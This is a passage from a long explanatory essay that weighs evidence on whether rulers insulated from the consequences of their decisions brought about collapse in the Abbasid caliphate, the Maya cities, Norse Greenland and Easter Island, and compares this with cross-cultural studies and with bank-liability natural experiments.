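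The long calm before the collapse also depends on an arbitrary choice to start this run with an elite of a thousandth of a person. At 2 per cent growth, that elite takes about 350 years to reach one whole person. Motesharrei's argument that a long stable period would let elites and their supporters dismiss warnings is plausible, but much of the stability in this run comes from that starting value.

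HANDY can produce a collapse without elites. If workers extract 5.5 times as much as in the first run, a society without elites dies out. In another run, a society with six non-workers for every worker avoids collapse, because everyone gets the same pay and fewer people are extracting. The damage elites do in HANDY comes from how much they eat and how fast they multiply, not from idleness or power. Motesharrei compares the different kinds of collapse to those of the Maya, Rome and Easter Island, but offers the model for thought experiments and does not fit it to data from any of them.

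A more recent study, *Carbon, Climate, and Collapse* (Savitsky, Burnett and Beckage, 2025), added a simple climate model to HANDY and ran 648 combinations of carbon emissions and ecosystem resilience. The population died out between 2394 and 2850 in every run with emissions above zero. Elites and commoners received equal pay in all 648 runs, so their numbers rose and fell together, and the results are no evidence for or against the danger of insulated elites.

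They do show that a delay can be harmful even when it protects everyone equally. Where ecosystems could tolerate more warming, people survived longer, emitted more and ended up with a hotter climate. Savitsky and colleagues warn that such a society might mistake its resilience for sustainability.

### What each theory predicts about shielded rulers

If Diamond is right, rulers who felt the effects of a problem early should have acted sooner than rulers who did not, even when both had the same information and resources. Their societies should also have survived similar shocks more often.

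Tainter's theory gives insulation a much smaller role. The same insulated rulers should look competent while the benefits of new canals and armies still exceed the resources they take, and incompetent once they no longer do. The society should then either collapse or be conquered, depending on its neighbours. The theory would be weakened if societies with similar demands on their resources and similar neighbours had very different fates according to how far their rulers shared the hardship.

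If Kemp's theory is right, exposing rulers to the danger should help less than limiting their power, because the contest for power would still favour ruthless people. For the same reason, replacing a bad ruler should not help for long. In the HANDY model, elites do harm only through their consumption, so an elite that made every decision but consumed the same as everyone else would do no harm.

The Abbasid case suggests a way to tell some of these explanations apart. The fixed tax protected the treasury only until peasants could no longer pay, and most of the fall in revenue from the region around Baghdad came between 845 and 915. If the caliphs had eased their demands once their own income fell, that would suggest shielding had been the problem. Tainter writes that the government instead demanded more production as yields fell, as we would also expect of rulers who felt the loss and were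 desperate for money.

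## Did insulated rulers ruin the Maya cities, Norse Greenland and Easter Island?

Diamond's argument became famous through the cases of the Maya cities, Norse Greenland and Easter Island, but their rulers left no records like the Abbasid treasury's revenue figures, which historians can compare with the state of the fields. The argument holds only if the rulers were safer from the danger than other people and were able to reduce it.

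The Maya kings ate well, but they could not control the droughts that helped bring down their cities, and many lost their thrones while commoners still lived nearby. Greenland's leading farmers were better protected than their neighbours and may have blocked one way out, but they caused few of the colony's troubles. Easter Island's population probably did not crash before Europeans arrived, and nobody has shown that the chiefs were shielded from the loss of the trees.

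### The Maya kings

Between about 750 and 1000, many cities in the southern Maya lowlands, which cover parts of Guatemala, Belize and Mexico, lost their kings and most of their people. In the New York Times essay, Diamond wrote that the kings could surely see the forests vanishing and the hills eroding, but were busy with wars and displays of wealth. In a lecture reported by The Pennsylvania Gazette, he said that the people eventually revolted and burned the royal palaces. The revolt is hard to reconcile with his remark that the kings were among the last to starve, because a king whose palace burned during a famine would have lost a great deal while many of his subjects were still alive.

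The Maya cleared forests, and soil washed off their hills. But mud from lakes in northern Guatemala suggests that erosion was fastest when farmers first cleared the land, centuries before the last kings. Drought has become a more prominent explanation than erosion for the cities' ruin, largely because of evidence from caves.

*Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* (2023) studied 1,600 years of rainfall using a stalagmite from a cave in Belize, whose chemistry preserves a trace of the rain that fell above. Between 700 and 800, when Maya political institutions began to break down, there was severe drought and the timing of the rains became much harder to predict. Maya farmers burned their fields in the dry season and planted just before the rains, so they needed to know when the rains would come.

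In *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico* (2025), James, Carolin and colleagues studied a stalagmite from a cave between the northern cities of Uxmal and Chichén Itzá. It grew about a millimetre a year, so they could take around 12 samples from each year's layer. Wet-season rain contains less of the heavy form of oxygen, which let them identify years without a proper wet season. Between 871 and 1021, they found eight droughts that lasted at least three years. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, give or take six years. The longest drought in the region's written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted ten years.

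A king could not end a 13-year drought, but he could influence how well his city was prepared for one. (Kings may also have made the droughts somewhat worse, because clearing forest can reduce local rainfall.) Uxmal stood in the Puuc hills, which have fertile soil but no permanent water within easy reach, so its people depended on reservoirs and cisterns. James and colleagues think good water management helped Uxmal survive several droughts before the longest one overwhelmed it.

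The kings seem to have lost power before all their people left. Dated inscriptions at Uxmal run only from 895 to 907, while estimates for the end of its political system centre on 950, and people may have stayed in some Puuc towns until the early 1000s. James and colleagues interpret the end of monument building as a sign that the political system was declining. But the order varied, since people left the smaller towns of Labna and Kiuic at about the time building stopped at Uxmal, or just before. The end of a dynasty also doesn't show that its members went hungry, because a king could lose his throne early and still eat well.

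Chichén Itzá fits poorly with Diamond's claim that living on other people's food made rulers careless. Its older quarter declined during the same droughts, but the city recovered and flourished into the late 900s, outlasting its neighbours. James and colleagues suggest that the tribute it collected from much of northern Yucatán may have helped. The tribute may also have left the towns that supplied it hungrier. The city also benefited from milder weather, with only three multi-year droughts in the region between 942 and 1022. It declined during an even longer dry period in the eleventh century.

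Maya warfare fits Diamond's claim that kings were distracted, but not his claim that they were insulated from the consequences of their decisions. In 738, the ruler of Quiriguá captured the king of Copán, a much larger city, and had him beheaded. In the early ninth century, attackers burned the royal quarter of Aguateca, in Guatemala, and its residents fled, leaving most of their belongings behind. Maya kings faced the dangers of war in person and fought anyway, perhaps because a king who disarmed alone would have been captured next.

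*The Role of Diet in Resilience and Vulnerability to Climate Change* (Ebert, Hoggarth and colleagues, 2019) bears most directly on who was vulnerable. It covers Cahal Pech, a medium-sized Maya centre in Belize. According to *Sulfur isotopes as a proxy for human diet and mobility*, people lived there from about 1200 BC until burials stopped between AD 850 and 900. The Maya had already been through a long drought between AD 100 and 300. Some large centres declined then, but many more went on to flourish. Ebert, Hoggarth and colleagues wanted to explain why the later drought was so much more destructive.

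The researchers pointed to diet. Eating a lot of maize leaves a recognisable chemical trace in people's bones, so burials from different centuries show how diets changed. A summary of the study, *Maize-centric diet may have contributed to ancient Maya collapse* (2019), explains that the elite came to prefer maize more strongly, which may have left the whole population more vulnerable to drought. Waters, in *Maize-Based Diet Of Ancient Maya, Vulnerability To Drought And Collapse Of Society*, adds that the elite probably also demanded more maize from local farmers.

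If the elite ate more maize than the villagers did, a failed harvest threatened their usual food more directly. But they could take the first share of whatever maize there was. Bones show what people ate over many years, not who went without in the last bad season. James and colleagues cite research on the region's food plants which found that maize can still produce a crop when the dry season lasts a few months longer than usual, while beans and squash probably fail. In a drought that lasts a year or more, all three fail. Maize was therefore the best of the three for the short droughts people often faced, but a poor choice for the rare long ones. Manioc, a root crop the Maya also grew, resists drought better.

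Maya rulers at Cahal Pech probably did make their subjects more vulnerable, but the rulers ate the same risky crop themselves. Even that finding may not hold for every city. Meyer, Ebert and colleagues write in *Modelling Resilience* that several causes acted at once, in combinations that varied across the lowlands.

### The chiefs and bishops of Greenland

Norse settlers arrived in Greenland from Iceland in about 985. They farmed in two areas on the south-west coast, the large Eastern Settlement and the smaller Western Settlement to its north. The Western Settlement ended in the late fourteenth century and the Eastern in the middle of the fifteenth. In *Collapse*, Diamond blamed the colony's chiefs and clergy. He wrote that they kept too many animals on fragile pasture, spent export earnings on luxuries and church furnishings, and refused to learn from the Inuit, who were living well on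 seals nearby. In his account, the chiefs starved too, like the Maya kings, only later than everyone else.

The archaeologist Thomas McGovern had already made this argument in more detail in a 1980 article, *Cows, Harp Seals, and Church Bells*. The richest farmers held the inner-fjord pastures that suffered least from bad weather, and their food was least likely to run out when the seals did not come. McGovern suggested that such "insulated decision-makers" could ignore how badly the economy was doing. Poor farmers had little power to insist on a change because they owed the rich farmers rents and tithes and borrowed cattle from them in bad years.

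McGovern also identified alternatives that the elite might have refused. The Norse could have moved some or all of their people to the outer coast, hunted sea mammals year-round, built boats from skins instead of scarce wood, and traded with the Inuit. But this would have reduced the value of pasture, on which the elite's authority rested, and mobile hunters would have been harder to tax and supervise. The church also had reason to discourage contact with the Inuit, because Inuit hunting methods came with rituals that it regarded as heathen magic. This is a clearer case of shielding than anything in Diamond's account of the Maya, because it includes protected rulers, an alternative and a selfish reason to reject it.

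McGovern later changed his mind. Smithsonian magazine's *Why Did Greenland's Vikings Vanish?* (2017) quotes him joking that it was a good thing nobody could make him give back his PhD, in which he had made the same case. In 1980, animal bones from one well-studied farm seemed to show that the Norse had hardly changed how they fed themselves as the climate got worse. Archaeologists later dug up more rubbish heaps and analysed human skeletons, and found that the Norse had changed this a great deal.

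Dugmore, McGovern and colleagues, in *Cultural adaptation, compounding vulnerabilities and conjunctures in Norse Greenland* (2012), report that food from the sea, most of it seal, rose from about 40 per cent of the Norse diet to about 80 per cent. Harp and hooded seals migrated along the coast in spring, as winter stores ran low, and crews from many farms hunted them together. Caribou were easier to overhunt, but the herds survived nearly 500 years of Norse hunting. Dugmore and colleagues see this as a possible sign of strict management from above. If they are right, the elite managed at least one shared resource well.

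The claim that the Norse overgrazed their land has also weakened. Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* that farming sped up soil erosion, but in far fewer places than many accounts suggest, and that it had little effect on the hay fields.

Several of the dangers that did grow were beyond any chief's control. After about 1250 the region cooled, storms increased and sea ice spread. Sediment from a lake beside one Norse farm shows no substantial cooling there, but it does show a long drying trend, which would also have reduced the hay crop. *Sea-level rise in Southwest Greenland as a contributor to Viking abandonment* (2023) used a computer model to show that the sea was rising too. The growing ice sheet pressed the land down, and its gravity pulled the ocean towards the coast. Together with a longer regional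 trend, this raised the sea by about three metres and flooded 204 square kilometres. Three-quarters of the known Norse sites lie within a kilometre of a flooded area, according to Columbia Climate School's *Vikings Abandoned Greenland Centuries Ago in Face of Rising Seas* (2023).

The colony's trade collapsed as well. Its most valuable export was walrus ivory, which hunters brought back from Disko Bay, hundreds of miles to the north. One cargo that reached Norway in 1327 held the tusks of about 260 walruses. Smithsonian magazine reports that it was worth more than all the woollen cloth that nearly 4,000 Icelandic farms sent to the king over six years. Then elephant ivory from Africa became easier to get, Russian traders began to supply walrus products, and the Black Death killed about half of Norway's people. The German merchants who took over North Atlantic trade wanted fish in bulk, which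 Greenland did not sell. Regular voyages from Norway stopped after the 1370s, and the Greenlanders had no timber to build ocean-going ships of their own. Dugmore, Keller and McGovern argue in *Norse Greenland Settlement* that these changes in trade may have done more than the climate to doom the colony.

The ivory trade is also the best remaining evidence against the chiefs and the church. The walrus hunt took young men away on a dangerous voyage at the height of the farming season. *Ancient DNA reveals the chronology of walrus ivory trade from Norse Greenland* notes that Greenlanders paid tithes and papal dues in ivory in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. The Norse apparently kept hunting walrus until the end, long after the market had declined. An elite that wanted wine, stained glass and church bells had a reason to continue the hunt even if other people died on it. But the same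 ivory paid for iron, which every farm needed, so ordinary farmers may have wanted the hunt to continue too.

The leading farmers were better protected. Jackson and colleagues found that high-status farms kept more cattle and could store more fodder, which helped them through long runs of bad years. Many poorer farms switched to goats, which are hardier.

The reserves that could have made a chief complacent also helped his neighbours. Dugmore and colleagues describe a computer model of Norse farming in which several bad years close together force small farms to slaughter so many animals that their herds can't recover. The large farms, which have better pasture and more animals, keep the whole system going. A poor farmer who relied on a chief's herd might end up as the chief's tenant, but without that herd his farm might have failed.

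The Norse never learned to hunt ringed seals through the winter ice, as the Inuit did. Dugmore and colleagues still count this as a failure in their 2012 study, but they blame the clergy less than McGovern did in 1980. Winter hunting took special equipment and skills that the Norse could probably have learned only by working closely with Inuit hunters, and the two peoples were sometimes at war. According to Icelandic annals, raiders killed 18 Greenlanders and carried off two boys in 1379. Dugmore and colleagues estimate that the colony could have lost 5 per cent of its active hunters in such a raid. They also suggest that the solidarity that made the communal seal hunts work may have made it harder for the Norse to accept foreign methods.

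Diamond made a similar point in *Collapse*, writing that the "social glue" that had helped the Norse master Greenland also undid them. Jackson and colleagues support part of his case, concluding that the Norse adapted in small steps and that their attachment to farming limited how much they could adapt. But a shared attachment to farming is different from a ruling class protecting itself at everyone else's expense.

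Greenland's elite therefore had the protection that Diamond's argument requires, but little control over the growing dangers. It is still unclear whether they blocked a move to the coast, or whether such a move would have saved the colony. In a 2013 talk reported by The Dartmouth, McGovern said that Diamond's version lets modern people feel smarter than the Norse. He found the newer account more frightening, because the Norse were clever and adaptable and died out anyway.

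### Easter Island's chiefs and statues

Polynesian settlers reached Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, by about 1250. In his 2003 lecture, Diamond said that the islanders cut down every tree for canoes, firewood and moving statues, and that their society then collapsed in an outbreak of cannibalism that killed 90 per cent of the population.

Diamond has explained the felling of the trees in several ways. In the same lecture, he said that much of it had a religious motive, because islanders wanted logs to transport and raise their giant statues. In his article for Times Higher Education, he wrote that the islanders could not have known what deforestation would do. *Collapse* puts more weight on rival chiefs who competed to put up ever larger statues. Only this last explanation blames rulers in particular, and even there the problem is competition between them. The chiefs could hardly have escaped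 the results, because the nearest inhabited island is more than 1,900 kilometres away and nobody could build a canoe fit for the journey without large trees. At most, a chief might have eaten better than other people while food was short.

The population crash is also doubtful. According to the collapse theory, about 15,000 people lived on the island before the disaster. European visitors in the eighteenth century estimated 1,500 to 3,000, so only 10 to 20 per cent would have survived. But the visitors' figures also fit a population that had always been small.

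Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, tested the theory with DNA from 15 islanders whose remains are in a Paris museum and who were probably all born before the 1860s. In a small population, certain gene variants at different points in the genome occur together more often than in a large one. This pattern fades over generations, so researchers can estimate a population's past size from the DNA of people born much later. The estimated population was lowest about 28 generations before these islanders were born and then grew steadily, with no dip in the 1600s, when the collapse supposedly happened.

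More than one history can produce the same curve, so the team also simulated many possible pasts, some of which included a crash in the 1600s. Simulations in which only 10 to 50 per cent of people survived did not match the real genomes, and the best match had no crash. This is strong evidence against the disaster Diamond described, but weaker evidence against a smaller one. The test compared crashes that killed at least half the population with milder ones, so it might have missed a famine that killed one person in five. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues also stress that their results measure only population, not damage to the environment.

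Radiocarbon dates support the same conclusion. Archaeologists can use the number of dated remains from each period to estimate roughly how many people were alive. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* compared four models of the island's population, three of which allowed for the effects of forest loss or a changing climate. There were too few dates to tell which model was best, but none of the models supported a collapse before European contact.

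Researchers have also tested the collapse theory by estimating how much food the island could produce. Islanders covered some of their fields with broken rock, which protected the soil and kept it moist. In 2024, Dylan Davis, Robert DiNapoli and colleagues used satellite images to map these rock gardens and found far fewer than earlier researchers had assumed. They concluded that the gardens probably could not have fed the large population that the collapse theory requires. Population estimates based on the gardens depend partly on how much food people got from the sea and from other fields.

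The archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, who worked with DiNapoli on several of these studies, also dispute Diamond's picture of island politics. They think people lived in small communities that shared fresh water and cooperated to build statues, without a powerful ruler. They have shown that a small team with ropes can "walk" an upright statue by rocking it, which would take much less timber than rolling it on logs. In 2025, Lipo, Hunt and colleagues published a three-dimensional model of the main statue quarry. The quarry has many separate work areas, and they concluded that independent groups had each carved their own statues.

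This is evidence against the idea that a single ruler directed the whole island's labour. It is weaker evidence against Diamond's theory of competition, because rival chiefs would also have had separate workshops. It is difficult to tell from a quarry whether neighbouring groups were cooperating, competing or both.

Hunt had argued that rats, which arrived with the settlers, did much of the damage to the forest by eating palm nuts. Diamond defended his account in *Science* in 2007, replying that rats had reached many other Pacific islands without destroying their forests. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues think that rats and people were probably both responsible. The islanders lost their forest and with it the means to build large canoes, a serious and lasting loss even if it did not kill most of them.

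The island's one well-documented population crash came later. In the 1860s, slave raiders from Peru kidnapped a third of the people. Smallpox followed, and eventually only about 110 islanders were left. The raiders were shielded from the loss, but Diamond's theory is about a society's own rulers, not outsiders. There is no good evidence that, before the raids, chiefs were protected from the loss of the forest or that they let it continue for that reason.

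### Why ruins rarely show what rulers knew

It can be hard to tell from ruins whether a ruler neglected a danger, never understood it, or tried to respond and failed. In the fourteenth century, as the climate worsened, the Norse built a new stone church at Hvalsey in Greenland's Eastern Settlement. The chiefs may have been showing off while their neighbours went short. Or they may have believed that God was the best protection against bad harvests, and built the church in response to the danger.

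Written sources are of limited help because people wrote them for other purposes. The last news from Norse Greenland comes from letters about a 1408 wedding at Hvalsey, which contain no reports of hardship. The archaeologist Ian Simpson told Smithsonian magazine that he would have expected some mention of trouble if there had been any. But people who wanted proof of a marriage had little reason to describe the hay harvest. Maya monuments are similarly limited, since kings used them to record the dates and events they wanted people to remember.

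Dating is another difficulty. To show that rulers ignored a drought, researchers need to know what those rulers did after it began. The last dated monument in the Puuc hills comes from about 910, and James and colleagues date a drought there to 912–916, give or take six years. The drought could therefore have been ending when the monument went up, or it could still have been eight years away. Even this exceptionally precise climate record can't show whether the king who commissioned the monument was ignoring a drought or had not yet seen one.

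Archaeologists have a better chance of finding out who was shielded. They can compare rich and poor graves, or the herds on large and small farms, to see whose diet worsened first. This would show whether rulers were shielded, but showing that it made them careless would also require evidence of the options they rejected.

McGovern did identify such choices in his early work on Greenland, but he also explained why the elite had resisted a change in diet. Later evidence showed that the Norse had largely made that change.

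## Did past societies with shared power withstand shocks better?

Societies in which more people had a say in government probably withstood climate disasters better. They tended to go through less upheaval afterward than societies under a dominant ruler. But well-governed states lasted about as long as autocratic ones, and their collapses were often more severe. These results come from comparisons of many societies, so they depend less on a few famous cases. However, most of the comparisons measure how widely rulers shared power rather than how much rulers stood to lose.

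### The cold years after 536

Some ancient societies filled their cities with images of their rulers, while others of similar size left almost no trace of theirs. Maya kings had their names and portraits carved on stone monuments, but archaeologists cannot clearly identify any leader of Teotihuacan, a city in the Valley of Mexico. In 1996, anthropologists including Richard Blanton, Gary Feinman and Peter Peregrine suggested that this difference reflected two ways of holding power. "Exclusionary" leaders keep most people out of politics and rely on a personal cult and a few loyal nobles. "Corporate" leaders govern through many officials, give feasts and present themselves as first among equals.

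Peregrine's index of shared power averages scores for five features of a society, including its leaders' privileges, how widely they shared authority and how much contact people had with outsiders. It does not count layers of government, since an empire can have many layers and still share power at each.

*Political participation and long-term resilience in pre-Columbian societies* (Peregrine, 2017) applied the index to 21 societies in the century before and the century after 15 natural disasters. Population, regional organisation and communal rituals were more stable where more people took part in politics. Peregrine warned that the sample was small and not random, and the data were coarse.

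A larger study, Peregrine's *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies* (2018), covered 33 societies and 22 disasters. It also tested a rival idea from psychology, that societies with strict social norms cope better. According to Jehn's *Participation, inclusion, democracy, and resilience* (2023), Peregrine judged strictness partly by how standardised a society's houses and pottery were. Shared power correlated with how well societies coped, but strictness did not.

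Peregrine's 2021 study, which Jehn also reviews, shows that the link may be strong. Large volcanic eruptions in 536, 540 and 547 dimmed the sun and cooled the northern hemisphere by one or two degrees. Peregrine scored how much 20 societies that lived through this changed in six respects: population, famine and disease, conflict, village organisation, regional organisation and ritual. Where the evidence allowed, he compared the 20 years before 536 with the 20 years after.

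Societies whose leaders had held power more tightly tended to change more, with a correlation of 0.465. Differences in power-sharing accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in how much societies changed. With only 20 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.75, so the link may be strong or very weak.

The results for individual measures are also unstable. On its own, power-sharing had a statistically significant link with only one of the six measures, conflict. When Peregrine allowed for the number of layers of government, the link with conflict disappeared, and links appeared with population, ritual and both kinds of organisation.

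The coders had to work from incomplete evidence. Two researchers read the sources on each point before scoring it, and Peregrine invited specialists to check the scores. But, as with Diamond's cases, knowing that a society collapsed may have biased their view of its rulers. Most kinds of change also count as failures of resilience, so a society that reorganised its government in response to famine would score as less resilient than one that kept a bad government.

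Peregrine thinks information and supplies move faster in an emergency when people from different communities and offices already deal with one another. This explanation has little to do with rulers' personal stakes. If he is right, shared power helps mainly by spreading information, and rulers who shared power may have cared no more about the danger than those who didn't.

Peregrine also tested four explanations of why conflict sometimes rises after a disaster: lost tax revenue, inequality, migration, and leaders' tight control over access to power. The evidence supported only the last. Leaders with such control may use violence to keep the resources they use to buy other nobles' support. This is closer to Diamond's picture of rulers who protect themselves at others' expense, although leaders who have to fight for their positions are not safe themselves.

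### Better government, harder falls

In *Moral Collapse and State Failure* (2020), Blanton, Feinman and colleagues studied how long good government lasts by scoring 30 premodern states on whether the state provided public goods, whether it could hear complaints and control its officials, and whether anything limited its rulers' power. Few of these states held elections, but some had fair taxes, public granaries or a way to remove a bad ruler.

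The main policies of the better-governed states lasted 166 years on average, compared with 152 years for the 14 more autocratic ones. The difference is too small to distinguish from chance. These figures also measure how long a regime kept its character, which can be shorter than the life of the state.

Autocratic states had more tax revolts, violent factional disputes and succession crises, but their final collapses tended to be milder. Blanton and colleagues called a collapse "major" if the whole territory suffered serious losses of population, trade and farming, and "minor" if the regime fell without much wider damage. Among the 19 states compared, those with major collapses had higher scores for good government, a difference that would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

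The researchers say they cannot fully explain this. They suggest that good governments had connected people through roads, markets and specialised trades, so more broke down when the state failed. Tainter's point about farmers may also apply. People who had received little from an autocratic government had less to lose when it disappeared.

Blanton and colleagues also try to explain how such states begin to fail. A government that depends on taxes from a broad population has to persuade people that it will treat them fairly and spend the money well. If its leaders break that trust, people become less willing to pay, public services decline and trust falls further. A king who lives mainly on wealth he controls himself can behave just as badly without losing as much revenue.

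The four examples are Ming China, the Mughal Empire, Rome and Venice. The founder of the Ming dynasty opened schools, supported village granaries and punished corrupt officials. Later emperors lost interest in governing. The Wanli emperor shut himself in his palace, avoided the officials who opposed him and used his eunuchs to collect money illegally. Flood control and policing deteriorated, rebellions followed, and the Manchus exploited poor border defences to bring down the dynasty in 1644.

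The Mughal emperor Aurangzeb abandoned the religious neutrality that had helped hold his empire together, taxed Hindus more heavily than Muslims and approved the destruction of new temples. In Rome, Commodus neglected the government to perform as a gladiator. Venice had strict rules for its elected head of state, the doge, and had impeached several. But in the 1620s, when the sons of Doge Giovanni Corner broke the rules on business and church appointments, the city's governing council, the Ten, did little. Venice's Great Council then gave the Ten more power.

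Only some of these leaders were shielded from the consequences of their decisions. Wanli could avoid officials he did not want to see, and both he and Aurangzeb died before the worst losses. Commodus was much more exposed, and assassins killed him. The Ten may have protected Corner because he belonged to their own class. If so, a rule against misconduct existed, but the people in charge of it did not want to enforce it.

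Blanton and colleagues say the leaders "inexplicably" gave up the principles that had built their states, so they do not claim that insulation was the reason. They also chose these four cases because the leaders' part in the decline was well documented. The cases show how a breach of trust can weaken a state, but not how often states fall that way or how many survived similar leaders. Venice lasted until 1797, more than 150 years after the Corner affair, and much of its trade moved to the Atlantic during that time.

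### Unequal towns that lasted slightly longer

Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, found a weak link between greater inequality and longer-lasting settlements. Diamond's argument might suggest the opposite, since the richest residents of unequal places can protect themselves more easily.

The study measured inequality in each settlement by the sizes of its houses, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the houses are the same size and approaches 1 if a few are vastly larger than the rest. It then compared inequality with how long people occupied the settlement. Because settlements lasted much longer in some regions than in others, it compared each one with its regional average.

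More unequal settlements lasted slightly longer. After the researchers controlled for region, population, the age of local farming and a settlement's place in the local hierarchy, the coefficient for inequality was 0.07. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least that strong about 6 per cent of the time. The coefficient for place in the hierarchy was four times as large. When the researchers analysed the five continental regions separately, they found no significant link between inequality and how long settlements lasted in any of them.

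Lawrence and colleagues do not think that inequality kept towns alive, because the more unequal towns did not last longer after the date of the measured houses. More likely, large towns had more varied economies and could take food and taxes from the surrounding villages, which made some residents rich and helped the town through bad years. The link between inequality and survival was stronger in larger networks of settlements. In places with no ranking of villages, towns and cities, the more equal settlements lasted longer.

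A long-lived town might therefore have survived at its villages' expense, as Chichén Itzá may have done by collecting tribute. Lawrence and colleagues could not test this because they lacked data on how long all the villages in each network lasted. They also point to large, long-lived cities with low inequality, including Athens, Teotihuacan and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley. The results give reason to doubt that inequality reliably shortens a settlement's life. They are weaker evidence about insulated rulers, because we can't tell from a big house whether its owner made the decisions or would have escaped a famine.

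### Do states become fragile with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues (2023) studied how long whole states last, using survival analysis borrowed from research on death in ageing people. For each age, they asked what share of the states that had lasted that long then ended. If age made no difference, a state would be as likely to end in its twentieth year as in its two-hundredth.

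An earlier study of 42 empires had found that, according to *The Mortality of States (MOROS)*, a chapter about the database that Scheffer and colleagues used. But Scheffer and colleagues had a larger sample, which Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* puts at 324 states over five millennia. They found that a state's risk of ending rose for about the first 200 years and then levelled off. A second database, with 291 societies, produced similar results, according to an article on the website Resilience.

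This pattern would be consistent with several theories of collapse, including Kemp's and Tainter's. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, complexity, inequality and exploitative institutions as possible causes, but their analysis does not distinguish between them. They also did not measure how insulated rulers were. A state can also end through conquest or a coup, after which most people may have lived much as before.

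The levelling off is also hard to interpret. Whatever weakens a state may stop getting worse after 200 years, or most of the fragile states may have gone by then, leaving sturdier ones whose risk was always lower.

### When hardship makes rulers share power

Peregrine's results might partly reflect the effect of disasters on politics. Benati and Guerriero (2023) argue in *Combining social sciences, geoscience and archaeology to understand societal collapse* that bad weather can push rulers into sharing power. In their model, a ruling group needs farmers to join it in projects such as irrigation, but cannot credibly promise to share the proceeds. Farmers cooperate anyway when harvests are good, but they need a firmer guarantee when harvests are poor, so the rulers give them some control over taxes and spending.

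Benati and Guerriero tested this with 44 Mesopotamian city-states and other political units between 3050 and 1750 BC. For each half-century, they scored the division of power from 1, where one group dominated, to 5, where temple, palace and town elites all competed. They estimated drought from a computer simulation of the region's past climate.

A half-century spent entirely in moderate drought raised the power-sharing score by 2.4 points and directly reduced a settlement's area by 92 hectares, compared with a half-century that had none. Shared power was associated with larger settlements, which offset 26 hectares of the loss, and extra public buildings offset another 5, for a total of about a third. The estimates are rough, especially the 92 hectares, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero by the usual standard.

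If the argument is right, it complicates Peregrine's comparison in two ways. Societies that share power may do so because they live in harsher places, in which case a simple comparison would understate the benefit of sharing power. Or earlier disasters may explain both the shared power and the quick recovery, by forcing rulers to make concessions and teaching societies to cope. Live Science's *30,000 years of history reveals that hard times boost human societies' resilience* reports on a study in *Nature* that found societies with more past setbacks recovered faster from later ones.

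The Mesopotamian rulers in this model share power out of self-interest, because they need the farmers' cooperation. The Abbasid caliphs also depended on farmers, but responded to falling yields by demanding more from them. Depending on other people can therefore lead a ruler either to bargain with them or to demand more of them.

### Shared power is not shared danger

Members of a council can share power while all being safe from the consequences of their decisions. Venice's Great Council consisted of prominent families. A single ruler can also be badly exposed to consequences, like the king of Copán, who was beheaded.

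The newest index also indicates who took part in decisions, but not who would have gone hungry if a decision went wrong. In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) scored 31 societies, some at more than one date, on 27 possible signs of autocracy. These include a palace more than five times the size of an ordinary house, monuments to a ruler and a lack of open spaces where people could gather.

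Feinman and colleagues' finding about money is closer to Diamond's idea. A government's source of revenue predicted autocracy better than its population size did. In *Scale Raises the Ceiling, but Fiscal Foundations Determine Whether Autocracy or Democracy* (Human Bridges, 2026), an article based on the study, Feinman explains that rulers who controlled mines, long-distance trade or the spoils of war did not need their people's consent, and that this wealth "insulated them from local constituencies". For example, a ruler with a silver mine can ignore a failed harvest for longer than one who depends on grain taxes.

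Sources of revenue might therefore be a better measure of shielding than the number of people in government. Blanton and colleagues had already found that states which relied on taxpayers were much better governed. Yet the better-governed states they studied did not last significantly longer, which is mild evidence against the idea that relying on taxpayers helps a regime survive. The measure would also need to account for how the taxes worked, as the Abbasids' fixed tax shows.

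A state's survival does not show that its rulers accepted a fair share of the loss, either. In *The Social Burden of Resilience*, Izdebski, Mordechai and White (2018) examined environmental shocks in the Roman, Byzantine and Ottoman empires. They found that the measures that helped each state survive burdened some groups more than others. An empire might withstand a famine because its rulers took the danger seriously, or because they could make the peasants suffer the losses.

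## Do people take more risk when others bear the loss?

Bankers, companies and legislators have behaved differently depending on how much they personally stood to lose. Most of the differences were modest, and some good studies found none. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an event or rule changes conditions for some people but not others, so researchers can compare the two groups. These experiments separate the effect of a personal stake from other influences much better than a comparison of ancient kingdoms can.

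### Bankers who could keep their wives' money

In nineteenth-century New England, a banker who owed money could lose his wife's property as well as his own. States then passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards. If two bankers in the same town had equally rich households and both their banks failed, the one who married before the law could lose everything, while the one who married after it would keep whatever his wife had brought to the marriage.

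Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Marital property laws limited the personal liability of bankers who married after the laws passed. Banks whose managers had married after one of these laws borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

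Men who married later were probably younger, and inexperience might explain some bad loans, but it doesn't easily explain why the effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Ignorance of the danger is not a full explanation either, since a banker who makes fraudulent loans usually knows something is wrong.

### When shareholders had to pay again

Most American banks once had double liability, which meant that if a bank failed, its shareholders could have to pay an additional amount up to the face value of their shares. Someone who had paid $100 for a $100 share could lose that money and then owe another $100. The rule was common from 1817 until 1933, and Senator John Sherman defended it in the 1860s as a way to stop shareholders and directors from running the bank recklessly.

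A few states had ordinary limited liability instead. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks under the two rules during the Great Depression. Banks with limited liability were 29 per cent more likely to get into serious trouble, which meant closing permanently or temporarily, selling out to another bank or raising emergency capital. If 20 in every 100 banks with double liability got into trouble, about 26 in every 100 with limited liability would.

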